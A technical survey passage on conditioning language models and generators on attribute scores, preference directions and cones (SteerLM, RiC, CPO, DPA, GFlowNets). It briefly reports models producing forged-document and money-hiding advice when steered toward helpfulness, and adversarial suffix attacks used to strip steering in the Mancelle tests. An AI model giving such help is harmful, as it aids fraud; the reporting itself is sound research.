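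In one example, the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. The agent then chooses between two actions, one of which adds (4, 0) and the other (0, 4). Suppose the target is (4, 4) and the first reward is (4, 0). The remaining target is then (0, 4), and a return-conditioned policy picks the action that adds it, so the agent always reaches (4, 4). If the agent cannot observe the first reward, it ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8) half the time, whatever rule it follows. For a user who values a result by its weaker score, this lowers the average value from 4 to 2.

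Rewards remain available after training in video games and simulators, but they can be harder to obtain for robots. Researchers may train a robot using motion-capture sensors or thermal cameras to measure its success, then deploy it without them. Vamplew and Foale note some cases where the policy doesn't need rewards during deployment, including fully deterministic environments and tasks where the only reward comes at the end. A language model scored only on its finished response belongs to the second group, because it receives no rewards to subtract from the desired return while it writes.

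Where rewards will be missing, Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict them. But this model learns averages, so it would predict (2, 2) for the first step in the example, and the policy still could not tell which reward had arrived. Suppose the agent also has a safe route that always earns (3, 3). If it sees the true rewards, it should take the risky route, which is worth 4, but if it sees only predictions, the risky route is worth 2 and the safe one is better. They therefore recommend using the predicted rewards during training as well, so that the policy learns which choice is best with the information it will actually have.

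## Language models conditioned on attribute scores

A language model can learn to meet targets in much the same way as a return-conditioned policy, with a whole response in place of an episode and the response's attribute scores in place of the return. During training, the prompt includes the scores of the response that follows, and the model learns to predict that response. After training, users put the scores they want in the prompt.

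### The basic recipe

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, proposed this as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they criticised for building in values that users cannot change when they run the model. SteerLM has four steps:

1. Train an attribute prediction model on responses that people have scored.
2. Use it to score every response in a larger dataset.
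3. Fine-tune a language model to produce each response, given the prompt and the response's scores.
4. Optionally, sample new responses from the tuned model, score them and train again.

In the four-response example, one training text in step 3 would be the prompt, then "detail 4, brevity 4", then response B. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in PCN, computed for each token of the response.

The method needs absolute scores because comparisons between responses don't give the user a level to request. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore had about 200 annotators rate responses individually. The dataset has 37,120 responses, each scored from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

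With these scores and an older dataset, they trained a predictor with 13 billion parameters and then a score-conditioned version of the open model Llama 2 70B. On MT Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the conditioned model scored 7.54, compared with 6.29 for the same model fine-tuned on the same responses without scores. Conditioning on scores lets a model learn from both good and bad responses and still produce good ones on request, instead of imitating both alike. However, the conditioned model's answers were also twice as long, which may have raised its grade. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 7.21 and took five times as much computing.

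Wang and colleagues used the same target in all of these tests, requesting 4 on every attribute except creativity, humour and toxicity, which they set to 0. They give much less evidence that users can steer the model. Raising the requested verbosity lengthened the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity moved the average reading level from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1, which few readers would notice.

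An outside reimplementation of SteerLM, reported in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), worked less well. It drifted far from its starting model, and its text had very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned the text very low probability. The reimplementation differed from the original in its training data, among other things, so the method itself may not be at fault.

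### What a perfect learner produces

The Bayes formula for return-conditioned policies applies here too. If x is the prompt, y a response and a the requested scores, a model that learns the training data perfectly produces responses with probability

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x).

The first factor is how likely the scorer is to give the response the requested scores, and the second is how often the response occurs without any request. If the scorer always gives the same response the same scores, the first factor is 1 when those scores match the request and 0 otherwise. The result is then the base model's distribution restricted to responses with the requested scores.

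As with return-conditioned policies, a request for (4, 4) therefore gives B, a request for (3, 3) gives the dominated D, and a request for (10, 10) has no defined answer because no training case has those scores. Among responses that match the requested scores, the model keeps the original proportions. If two answers both scored (4, 4) and one was three times as common, it would still be three times as common after the request, even if it was worse in some way that nobody scored.

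The scale has to be fine enough to separate the responses. If the rater recorded only low, medium and high, B and D might both count as medium on both attributes, and a model asked for that combination would return each of them half the time.

Real scorers also make errors. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) allow for this by treating each predicted score as the centre of a range of possible ratings. They chose the spread to match their data, and in the middle of the scale its standard deviation is about a tenth of the scale's length, or one point out of ten. The table applies a one-point standard deviation to the four-response example, assuming that errors are normally distributed and independent between the two attributes.

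| Request | Exact scores | Scores with a one-point spread |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | B 100% | B 73%, D 27% |
| (3, 3) | D 100% | D 73%, B 27% |
| (10, 10) | Undefined | B, over 99.9% |

When the scores have a spread, even the impossible request for (10, 10) has an answer. The ideal model returns B because B is the closest response in straight-line distance, at 8.5 points, compared with 9.9 for D and 10 for A and C. If the spread were three points instead of one, B's share would fall to 34% and A and C would have 29% each, so a less certain scorer moves the result back towards the base model.

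However, no real model would learn this answer from data. With a one-point spread, fewer than one training example in a trillion would have the label (10, 10).

### Finding examples near the front

Some targets are feasible but very rare in the data. Most responses are ordinary on every attribute, while one near the Pareto front usually has to be much better than average on several at once. If two scores were independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% of responses would be at least two standard deviations above average on each, but only 0.05% would be on both. In a dataset of 160,000 responses, that is about 80, and there would be fewer if the attributes conflicted.

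Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, found this kind of clustering in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. Their method, RiC, starts with the basic recipe. Reward models score every response, and RiC rescales each score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, rounds it to one decimal place and adds it to the prompt. After fine-tuning on these examples, the model generates more of its own:

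1. RiC picks 20,000 training prompts at random and gives each an ambitious target, with the maximum on every attribute but one and a random level on the last.
2. The model answers the prompts, and the reward models score the answers.
3. RiC discards any answer that fails to beat a threshold on at least one attribute. The usual threshold is the level that 70% of responses fall below.
4. The model trains on the remaining answers, together with some of the original data that pass the same filter.

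In step 4, RiC, like PCN, labels each answer with the score it received rather than the requested score, so it does no harm that most requested scores are unattainable.

The filter can discard efficient responses that lie in a dent in the front. In the four-response example, any threshold between 4 and 10 keeps A and C but discards both D and B, which is efficient. A rule that removed only dominated responses would keep B. Yang and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from training on the generated answers and only a little from the filter. Omitting the filter would therefore sacrifice little of the improvement, and seems wise when the user wants responses in a dent.

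### How well Rewards-in-Context worked

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on two tasks. The first was acting as a helpful assistant, with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The second was summarising Reddit posts, with two rewards for how much people like a summary and one for faithfulness to the post. One comparison method trains a separate model with reinforcement learning for each weighting of the rewards. The other, Rewarded Soups, trains one model per reward and averages the models' parameters in proportion to the user's weights.

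RiC was far cheaper on the assistant task with two rewards:

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, five weightings | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded Soups | 622.7 |
| RiC, original data only | 54.0 |
| RiC, one round of generated data | 103.6 |
| RiC, two rounds | 153.2 |

Two rounds of RiC took about a tenth as long as five reinforcement learning runs, or roughly half as long as one. RiC would therefore save computing time even for a user who wanted only one trade-off.

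RiC also reached a better front of average scores than either comparison method on all four pairs of rewards tested. Yang and colleagues suggest that part of its advantage on the summaries may come from the starting model. The original Llama model was already faithful to the posts, and ordinary fine-tuning made it less so. Both comparison methods started from the fine-tuned version, while RiC started from the original and could recover the original's faithfulness when prompted for a high score.

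These experiments provide less evidence about whether users get the levels they name. The user supplies weights, which RiC converts into a target, and the plots show the resulting average scores. With a single reward, the team compared requested and obtained scores, and the obtained average rose with the request. The request therefore works as a control, but scores can rise with it without matching the requested level. The scores are also averaged over 2,000 prompts, so they cannot distinguish balanced answers from a mixture of extreme ones.

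The same method works for images. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator with about a billion parameters, on 120,000 captioned pictures. One reward predicted how attractive people would find an image, and the other measured how small its file was after JPEG compression. On 1,000 new captions, giving more weight to attractiveness produced more detailed pictures that were harder to compress, and giving it less weight did the reverse. RiC also scored higher than the original generator on both rewards with only the first stage of training.

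Yang and colleagues' method did poorly when the two rewards tended to rise together. They tested two reward models trained on similar data, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60, and two rewards measuring the length and reading level of summaries, with a correlation of 0.35. Neither pair produced a clear Pareto front. They suspect that the model learned to follow one score and ignore the other, which would work reasonably well on the training data because each score partly predicts the other. The problem could easily affect other sets of attributes. In HelpSteer, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.85, so few responses are high on one and low on the other.

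Anyone who can set the scores can also use them to get harmful responses. In one test conversation, a user wanted help getting a job as a bank teller under a false identity. The model generated a list of the forged documents the user would need when all the weight was on helpfulness, and a reply that it did not understand the question when all the weight was on harmlessness. Yang and colleagues warn that every method of this kind has the same weakness and recommend extra checks and filters.

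### Training towards the ideal distribution

Ordinary fine-tuning on scored responses converges to the ideal distribution only if the training data already have the right proportions of prompts, scores and responses, which they usually do not. *HelpSteer2* therefore introduces SteerLM 2.0, which uses the Bayes formula as an explicit training goal.

The method starts from a finished SteerLM model, and takes ten responses from it for each prompt. Each response gets the weight

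P(a | x, y) × P(y | x) / Q′(y | a, x),

where Q′ is the probability that the SteerLM model gave it. The scorer supplies the first factor, and a model fine-tuned without scores supplies the second. Dividing by Q′ corrects for how often the SteerLM model already produces the response. The method then rescales the ten weights to sum to 1.

Suppose the user asks for (4, 4), and the ten responses are two copies of A, five of B, two of C and one of D, in line with the model's actual probabilities. With a one-point spread in the scores, the weights come out as follows:

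| Response | Share of the ten samples | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | Almost 0% |
| B | 50% | 73% |
| C | 20% | Almost 0% |
| D | 10% | 27% |

The second column of figures matches the ideal distribution in the earlier table. Training then raises the probability of B and D and lowers that of A and C. D gains because the scorer assigns some probability to it deserving a (4, 4), so uncertainty in the scores leads to variation in the output.

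The method can only reweight the responses it samples. If all ten were A or C, in equal numbers, they would all have the same weight after rescaling, because A and C are equally far from the target. The model would learn nothing from that prompt, even though both are far from what the user requested.

Wang and colleagues tested SteerLM 2.0 on Llama 3 70B. The model scored 8.17 on MT Bench with the original recipe, and two rounds of the new training raised this to 8.24 and then 8.28. Scores on two other tests of helpfulness did not improve, going from 39.3 to 39.1 on Arena Hard and from 31.1 to 29.9 on AlpacaEval.

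The experiments again used only one target, with 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity. The team lowered the last two from 4 because responses in the new dataset were about three times as long as those in the old one, and asking for the maximum gave worse answers. The team developed the second version of SteerLM to match requested scores more closely than the first, but these benchmarks measure overall quality, so they do not test whether it does.

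The ratings limit how precise a target can be. At least three annotators rated each response in *HelpSteer2*, and the team removed about half of all annotations to improve consistency. After this filtering, agreement between annotators was 0.79 for helpfulness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity, where 1 is perfect agreement. A complexity of 2 therefore means somewhat different things to different people, and a model trained on their ratings cannot determine whose interpretation is right.

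### Penalising the distance from the target

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, let the user set levels for some attributes and leave the rest for the model to maximise. Their method, CPO, begins with the basic recipe and then adds a second stage based on direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In CPO, the preferred response is the one with the higher value of

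R = Σ ωᵢgᵢ,

where gᵢ = −λᵢ|pᵢ − cᵢ| if the user has set a level for attribute i, and gᵢ = pᵢ otherwise.

Here pᵢ is the response's score, cᵢ is the requested level, ωᵢ is the weight on the attribute, and λᵢ sets how heavily missing that level is penalised. The absolute value penalises a response as much for exceeding the level as for falling short of it, as in goal programming.

With λ = 1, the four responses get these values:

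| Request | Weights (detail, brevity) | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail 3, brevity 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | −5 | −1 | −5 | 0 | D |
| Detail 4, brevity 4 | 0.5, 0.5 | −5 | 0 | −5 | −1 | B |
| Detail 4, brevity as high as possible | 0.5, 0.5 | −3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | C |
| Detail 4, brevity as high as possible | 0.7, 0.3 | −4.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | B |
| Detail 10, brevity 10 | 0.5, 0.5 | −5 | −6 | −5 | −7 | A or C |

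If the user sets both levels and a response matches them exactly, CPO selects that response for any positive weights, because its penalty is zero and every other response has a negative value. CPO can therefore select B, which no weighted sum of the scores can do, but it also selects D when the user asks for (3, 3).

When the user sets a level for only one attribute, the developer's weights still determine whether the model meets it. Someone who asks for a detail score of 4 and as much brevity as possible presumably wants B, the shortest response with that much detail. With equal weights, the objective ranks C, the single line, higher because its 6 extra points of brevity outweigh a miss of 4 points on detail. B ranks first only if the weight on detail is above 0.6, or above 0.75 if λ is 0.5, the value Guo and colleagues used when building their training data. Treating the requested level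 as a minimum would select B regardless of the weights, since B has the most brevity of any response with at least 4 points of detail.

Impossible requests also make the result depend on the weights again. No response scores above 10, so for a request of (10, 10) the penalty is the weighted sum of the shortfalls, and minimising it is the same as maximising a weighted sum of the scores. B then has a lower weighted sum than either extreme.

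Guo and colleagues found in their experiments that as λ increased, the model followed requests more closely, while its performance first improved and then declined. Very high or very low values of ω weakened control over honesty but hardly changed control over helpfulness. Guo and colleagues recommend 0.4 for both settings as a compromise.

### What the second stage adds

The experiments used Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Users could request levels from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows average grades for requests that set one attribute at a time. "Imitation" is the first stage alone, and "imitation + DPO" adds ordinary preference training that doesn't use the requested levels.

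| Attribute | Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Imitation | 4.48 | 5.55 | 6.11 | 6.50 | 6.63 |
| | Imitation + DPO | 6.46 | 6.53 | 6.51 | 6.81 | 6.83 |
| | CPO | 1.29 | 2.12 | 5.33 | 6.87 | 6.92 |
| Honesty | Imitation | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.96 | 8.26 | 8.54 |
| | Imitation + DPO | 8.30 | 8.07 | 8.50 | 8.56 | 8.78 |
| | CPO | 5.36 | 6.86 | 6.32 | 8.34 | 8.80 |
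| Harmlessness | Imitation | 5.1 | – | – | – | 6.3 |
| | Imitation + DPO | 7.5 | – | – | – | 7.2 |
| | CPO | 1.56 | – | – | – | 7.64 |

Ordinary preference training removed most of the control the model had learned through imitation. The model became more helpful at every requested level, but the difference in helpfulness between the lowest and highest levels shrank from 2.2 points to 0.4. CPO widened the difference to 5.6 points, mostly by making the model much less helpful when the user asked for a low level.

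Equal steps in the requested level produce very unequal changes in the output. Raising the helpfulness request from 2 to 3 adds 3.2 points, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds almost nothing. For honesty, answers requested at level 3 get a lower grade than those requested at level 2. A user could rely on the model to respond differently to low and high requests, but not to produce an answer at a chosen level in between.

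CPO averages 7.69 across the three attributes, compared with 6.71 for the best competitor trained on the same data, but each of its three grades comes from a model asked for a high level of that attribute. When all three tests use the same request, CPO averages 6.26, 6.71 or 5.92, depending on the attribute requested, so its best average only equals the competitor's. Asking for harmlessness raised that grade to 7.30 but cut helpfulness from 7.11 to 4.09. A user who knows which quality matters for each prompt can benefit from switching requests, but improving one quality can still lower another.

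In one example from Guo and colleagues, a user asked how to hide money from the police. When they set helpfulness and honesty to 5, the model listed ways to do it. When they also set harmlessness to 5, the model explained that this was illegal and suggested lawful ways to protect savings. The added score changed the answer here, but a single conversation is weak evidence.

### Building the control into pretraining

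These methods all put the requested scores in the prompt as text, where later text can override them. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the control signal its own input and trains the model to use it from the start. Most language models learn to follow requests only after pretraining, which makes up nearly all of their training and consists of predicting text from the internet.

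Mancelle-3B has about 3 billion parameters. During pretraining, each document is divided into segments. A sparse autoencoder, which is a network that expresses another model's internal activity as a long list of features, identifies the topics and styles in each segment. The team filtered and grouped the autoencoder's 65,536 features into 844 units, each with a description in words. One part of Mancelle takes as input a selection of units marked as present or absent in the next segment, and passes the result to the part that generates the text. Information flows only in that direction, so the text cannot change the signal.

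As in SteerLM, the training examples carry labels that describe the text to be predicted. The model would learn to ignore these labels if it could easily guess the continuation from the preceding text. To prevent this, the team cut documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and joined the pieces to other documents. The model also learns to predict the units of the next segment, so it can supply its own signal when the user gives none.

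To test how much of this was possible without new pretraining, the team fine-tuned two versions of Pythia-2.8B, an older open model of similar size. The SteerLM-style version had up to four of the same units in its prompt, each with a level from 0 to 10. The other version had an ordinary written instruction describing the wanted concept. The team trained both on several hundred thousand conversations, most of which had replies written around some concept.

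A language model gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The team then attacked the models by adding text to the end of the user's instruction. This text was designed to remove the concept from the reply while keeping the reply fluent. One attack used a language model to propose and revise the text, and another trained an attacker with reinforcement learning.

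| Method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Concept score kept after the first attack | Concepts removed by the second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, signal computed from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle, signal computed from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, SteerLM-style | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 | 73% | 11 of 33 |
| Pythia, written instruction | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 | 85% | 21 of 47 |

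Without an attack, the SteerLM-style model expressed the concept about as strongly as Mancelle when both worked from a description, and it followed instructions better. Mancelle also has a simpler mode that chooses units by matching their descriptions to the concept, which is how the SteerLM-style model got its units. In that mode, Mancelle's concept score was 1.10, slightly below the SteerLM-style model's 1.13. The advantage of the separate input is resistance to attack. When the attacker could optimise the numerical inputs directly instead of writing words, the two Pythia versions kept only 33–42% of their concept scores, while Mancelle kept at least 81%.

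The two base models had different pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the separate input. A smaller experiment comes closer, because the team trained a Mancelle model of about 400 million parameters and a conventional model of similar size on the same data. After attacks, the smaller Mancelle had concept scores of 1.25 to 1.50, compared with at most 0.83 for the best method on the conventional model.

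This robustness requires a lot of computing. The team estimates that labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computing as pretraining, so it reused its labelled data for almost ten passes. Mancelle also did slightly worse than the fine-tuned Pythia on most general benchmarks, which Castillo and colleagues attribute to the repeated data. An attacker who could write directly into the model's internal layers still removed most of the steering.

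Mancelle's users choose a concept and a strength, rather than a level for each attribute, such as 4 out of 10, and they have to find the effect of the strength by trial. For signals computed from examples, doubling the strength from 3 to 6 raised the average concept score from 0.37 to 1.31. The SteerLM-style model did have numerical levels in its prompt, but the team set them according to how well each unit matched the concept and never varied them. Its score of 1.13 therefore measures how strongly the model expressed a concept, not whether requesting level 4 produces less of it than requesting level 8.

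## Preference directions and their two meanings

Some methods take a direction instead of a list of levels. A direction is a vector in which only the proportions between entries matter, so papers usually scale it to length 1, meaning that the squares of its entries add up to 1. For example, (0.8, 0.6) has length 1 because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

Papers use the word for two different instructions. In some, (0.8, 0.6) is a weight vector, with 0.8 on detail and 0.6 on brevity. In others it is a ratio, so the response should have about 4 points of detail for every 3 of brevity, and as many of both as possible. The two readings often select different responses from the four-response example:

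| Direction (detail, brevity) | Read as weights | Read as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | A or C | B |
| (0.8, 0.6) | A | B |
| (0.89, 0.45) | A | None |
| (0.99, 0.11) | A | A |

The rule in the last column is to pick the response with the highest sum of scores among those within 11.5 degrees of the direction. The molecule-design experiments described below use this rule.

### Directions as weights

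Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), introduced in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024; not the HelpSteer team), uses the first meaning. It trains a single language model to take a direction v in its prompt and maximise the weighted sum v·r, where r is the vector of attribute scores.

Unlike the weight vectors discussed so far, v may have negative entries. The attributes in DPA are helpfulness and verbosity, and someone who wants short answers gives verbosity a negative weight, as in (0.8, −0.6). Suppose we replace brevity in the four-response example with verbosity, defined as 10 minus brevity. With weights of 0.8 on detail and −0.6 on verbosity, A gets 2, C gets 0, B gets −0.4 and D gets −1.8. Weights of 0.8 on detail and 0.6 on brevity give the same ranking, with every total 6 points higher.

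Negative weights do not help select B, because it lies inside the triangle with corners A, C and D. A weighted sum over a triangle is always highest at a corner, whatever the signs of the weights. Negative weights on both detail and brevity can select D, the dominated response.

DPA starts with a reward model that scores several attributes. The team added an output layer to Mistral-7B and trained it to predict human ratings from HelpSteer and GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each. Training minimised the squared error. The reward model gives ten scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and DPA uses the verbosity score and an average of four others, which serves as helpfulness. Each round of training then has four steps:

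1. Pick prompts at random, with five directions for each.
2. Generate 16 responses to each prompt for each direction.
3. Score the responses, keep the one with the highest v·r and discard the other 15.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on the kept responses, with the direction written in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message).

The new model generates the responses for the next round, which uses the other half of the prompts so that the model cannot repeat memorised answers. About 15% of the fine-tuning data are original UltraFeedback responses, included to stop the model from losing other abilities. The first round needs a model that can already vary its answers on request, so the team trained a SteerLM model. DPA therefore begins with a score-conditioned model and replaces its target scores with weights.

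The training directions ranged from (1, 0), which ignores verbosity, to (0.71, −0.71), which penalizes a point of verbosity as much as it rewards a point of helpfulness. Wang and colleagues saw no need to reward verbosity, since longer answers already tend to get higher helpfulness scores. The range also leaves out anyone who cares more about brevity than about helpfulness. In the four-response example, A scores highest for every direction in this range except (0.71, −0.71), where it ties with C.

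### Results on Mistral-7B

After four rounds of about 60 GPU hours each, the team tested the model on 2,000 new prompts with ten directions. The average scores formed a curve that dominated SteerLM, Zephyr-β (a version of Mistral-7B trained with ordinary DPO) and the starting model. Each round's curve also dominated those from earlier rounds. The scores came from the same reward model used to choose the training responses, so the test favours DPA.

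AlpacaEval 2.0 is a more independent check because GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers. DPA beat SteerLM there too, but was only competitive with Zephyr-β. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo score answers by different criteria. If so, some of the improvement on the first test was specific to the reward model.

### How often sampling keeps B

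B never has the highest v·r among all four responses, but it can have the highest among those the model samples. At equal weights on detail and brevity, DPA keeps B only if the sample contains B and neither A nor C, which has probability 0.2ⁿ − 0.1ⁿ with n samples from the base model. If the weight on detail is 0.65 instead, B has a higher v·r than C, so DPA keeps B whenever the sample contains B but not A, which has probability 0.6ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ.

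| Samples per prompt | B kept, equal weights | B kept, 0.65 on detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 3% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.15% | 6.7% |
| 16 | Almost 0% | 0.03% |

A user who wants B is therefore unlikely to get it with either equal or lopsided weights, though lopsided weights give a better chance. Repeating the procedure lowers that chance further, because if the model learns to imitate the best of four samples perfectly, taking the best of four from the new model is the same as taking the best of 16 from the original.

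Wang and colleagues defend weighted sums by arguing that varying the weights covers a large part of the front. That is reasonable when average scores are what matter, but not when a user wants each answer to be balanced.

Every direction is valid in DPA, so users cannot request an unachievable combination of attribute levels, as the team notes SteerLM's users can. But they also cannot specify the levels they want. The direction (0.8, −0.6) sets how much helpfulness to give up for a shorter answer, and the resulting length depends on which responses are available. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026) still uses weights in this way.

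### Directions as ratios

In the second meaning, the direction defines a ray that starts at zero on every attribute and extends outwards. All points on a ray have the same ratio between their scores, and the method looks for the farthest attainable one. The ray for equal scores passes through D at (3, 3) and then B at (4, 4), so the method selects B. A and C have higher weighted totals, but they lie 45 degrees away from the ray. The method does not compare weighted totals, so it can select points in a dent in the front.

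A ratio preserves the proportions between a target's levels but not their magnitude. The targets (3, 3), (4, 4) and (10, 10) therefore define the same ray and lead to B. The prototype achievement function also gives B for all three, but it depends on the differences between the levels rather than their proportions.

Proportions make sense only if zero on each scale means something. If a rater scored from 1 to 11 instead of from 0 to 10, a response at (8, 2) would move to (9, 3), and its ratio would change from 4:1 to 3:1. The same shift wouldn't change a ranking by weights, because it adds a constant to every score on a scale. Using proportions is a practical problem for language models because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between scores, which leaves the zero point arbitrary.

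### A cone around the ray

Few discrete choices lie exactly on a given ray, so Roy, Bacon and colleagues widen the ray into a cone in *Goal-conditioned GFlowNets for Controllable Multi-Objective Molecular Design* (2023). A molecule is inside the cone if the cosine of the angle between its score vector and the wanted direction is at least 0.98, which corresponds to an angle of at most about 11.5 degrees. Molecules inside the cone receive the sum of their scores as a reward, and all others receive zero.

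A GFlowNet (generative flow network) builds an object step by step and learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. In these experiments, it joins fragments into molecules. GFlowNets usually raise the reward to a power to favor the best objects, and here the power was 60. The table shows what an ideal GFlowNet would produce if the four responses were its only possible objects.

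| Instruction | Power | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 29% | 24% | 29% | 18% |
| Equal weights | 60 | 50% | Almost 0% | 50% | Almost 0% |
| Cone around equal scores | 1 | 0% | 57% | 0% | 43% |
| Cone around equal scores | 60 | 0% | Almost 100% | 0% | Almost 0% |

The base probabilities play no part, because a GFlowNet learns from rewards alone and does not start from a language model's habits.

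The hard boundary makes learning more difficult because most early attempts fall outside the cone and receive no reward. Roy and colleagues store the last 100,000 attempts and train on random samples of these. They also relabel some failed attempts with a new direction and the corresponding reward, much as Pareto Conditioned Networks label an episode with the return it achieved. Inside the cone, they reduce the reward gradually to 20% at the edge to encourage results near the centre.

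### Molecules on dented fronts

The main task had two objectives, which were how well a molecule was predicted to bind to a protein called sEH and how much it resembled known drugs. To create fronts of different shapes, Roy and colleagues set the reward to zero for every molecule whose scores fell in chosen regions. They compared their network with one that takes weights as input, averaging results over three runs.

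| Shape of the front | Correlation, weights | Correlation, cones | Evenness, weights | Evenness, cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.905 | 0.967 | 2.17 | 2.47 |
| Convex | 0.673 | 0.953 | 1.91 | 2.24 |
| Concave | 0.830 | 0.926 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| Sharply concave | 0.855 | 0.915 | 1.63 | 1.92 |
| Several dents | 0.700 | 0.946 | 1.87 | 2.38 |

The correlation is between each input entry and the corresponding score of the molecule produced. Evenness measures how uniformly the molecules spread along the front, and higher is better. On concave fronts, the network with weights mostly produced molecules near the two ends, as expected from the geometry, while the network with cones also covered the middle.

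The average distance from points on the concave front to the nearest molecule was almost the same with weights (0.272) as with cones (0.266). This measure needs only one good molecule near each point, and the network with weights did produce a few molecules in the concave part. A GFlowNet samples instead of always choosing the maximum, so with weights it can still reach the middle of a concave front, but rarely does.

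The correlations also make the cones look somewhat better than they are, because Roy and colleagues discarded any molecule that missed its cone before measuring. This is easy to do in practice, but it removes the failures from the comparison. The cones' advantage was larger with more objectives. When ease of synthesis and molecular weight were added, for a total of four, the correlation was 0.893 with cones and 0.612 with weights. The cones also did better on distance, at 0.303 against 0.370.

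### When a direction is empty

Some cones contain no responses. In the four-response example, A lies at 0 degrees from the detail axis, B and D at 45, and C at 90. With a tolerance of 11.5 degrees, a cone contains a response only if its direction is between 0 and 11.5 degrees, between 33.5 and 56.5, or between 78.5 and 90. Almost half of all directions give an empty cone. In those directions, every response has a reward of zero, and the ideal GFlowNet produces all possible responses equally often, including very poor ones.

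Such samples are easy to filter out, but generating them wastes effort, and empty directions become more common as the number of objectives grows. Roy and colleagues therefore keep a table of directions and learn which ones are worth trying:

- For the first quarter of training, the program picks directions uniformly and records which direction each molecule lands closest to.
- From then until three quarters of the way through, a direction that it has tried, but that no molecule has landed closest to, is a tenth as likely to come up as the others. The records keep updating.
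- For the last quarter, the table stays fixed.

With three or four objectives, the share of molecules inside their cones rose as soon as the program began using the table. The table made little difference with two objectives because there were few empty directions to avoid.

This sampler suits a chemist who wants varied candidates and does not mind which directions they come from, but it does not help a user who insists on an empty direction. The table grows exponentially with the number of objectives, so the team proposed replacing it with a second GFlowNet that builds directions one entry at a time. *Pretraining Generative Flow Networks with Inexpensive Rewards for Molecular Graph Generation* (2025) mentions a later method, Retrospective Backward Synthesis, that addresses the sparse rewards of goal-conditioned GFlowNets.

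A cone can also contain only dominated responses. Suppose we add a fifth response at (4, 9), which has as much detail as B and 5 more points of brevity. It lies 21 degrees from the ray for equal scores, so the cone excludes it and the method still returns B, which is now dominated. An achievement function with the reference point (4, 4) would return the new response. A ratio penalises extra brevity, as goal programming does, because improving one score alone moves a response off the ray.

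### Searching along a ray during training

Exact Pareto search applies the idea to training a neural network on several tasks, where each objective is a loss to minimise. It first appeared in *Multi-Task Learning with User Preferences* (2020), and Mahapatra and Rajan (2021), in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, give an extended account. The user supplies a preference number rᵢ for each task, and the method looks for an efficient network whose losses satisfy

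r₁l₁ = r₂l₂ = … = rₘlₘ.

With preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, the second loss should be four times the first.

This ray starts at zero loss, which is the ideal point (10, 10) in the four-response example if we define the loss on each attribute as 10 minus the score. For equal preferences, the ray still meets B before D. For other ratios, the starting point changes which points the ray passes through. A ray from zero with scores in a 4:1 ratio passes through (4, 1) and (8, 2), while a ray from the ideal point with losses in a 1:4 ratio passes through (9, 6) and (8, 2).

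To reach the ray, exact Pareto search lets some losses rise while it brings the losses closer to the target ratio, then reduces all of them together once it is near the ray. A method that always reduces every loss at once stops at the first efficient point it finds, which is usually not on the ray. Each step of exact Pareto search requires solving only a small optimisation problem with one variable per task, so the method remains practical for large networks.

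Mahapatra and Rajan prove convergence under mild conditions, but only to a point that is efficient among similar networks. If the ray misses the front, the method stops where the ray crosses the boundary of the attainable set. If the ray misses the boundary too, the method finds the boundary point closest to the desired ratio. The result can therefore be dominated, as with the cone.

In one test, a small network had to classify two overlapping images at once. On three datasets with five preferences each, exact search came closer to the requested rays than an earlier method that divides the front into regions, and was more accurate on each task. Training on a weighted sum did worst, partly because the training budget was fixed and opposing gradients partially cancelled each other, which made each step smaller.

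*ParetoHqD* uses a ray from the ideal point to choose training data for language models. It converts the user's weights into levels by moving up each attribute's range in proportion to its weight. In the four-response example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become the point (7, 3), and the ray runs from (10, 10) through it. It then collects the efficient responses in a dataset. If there are too few, it also collects the responses that are efficient among the rest, and repeats this until it has enough. For each preference, it fine-tunes a separate model on the collected responses nearest to that preference's ray.

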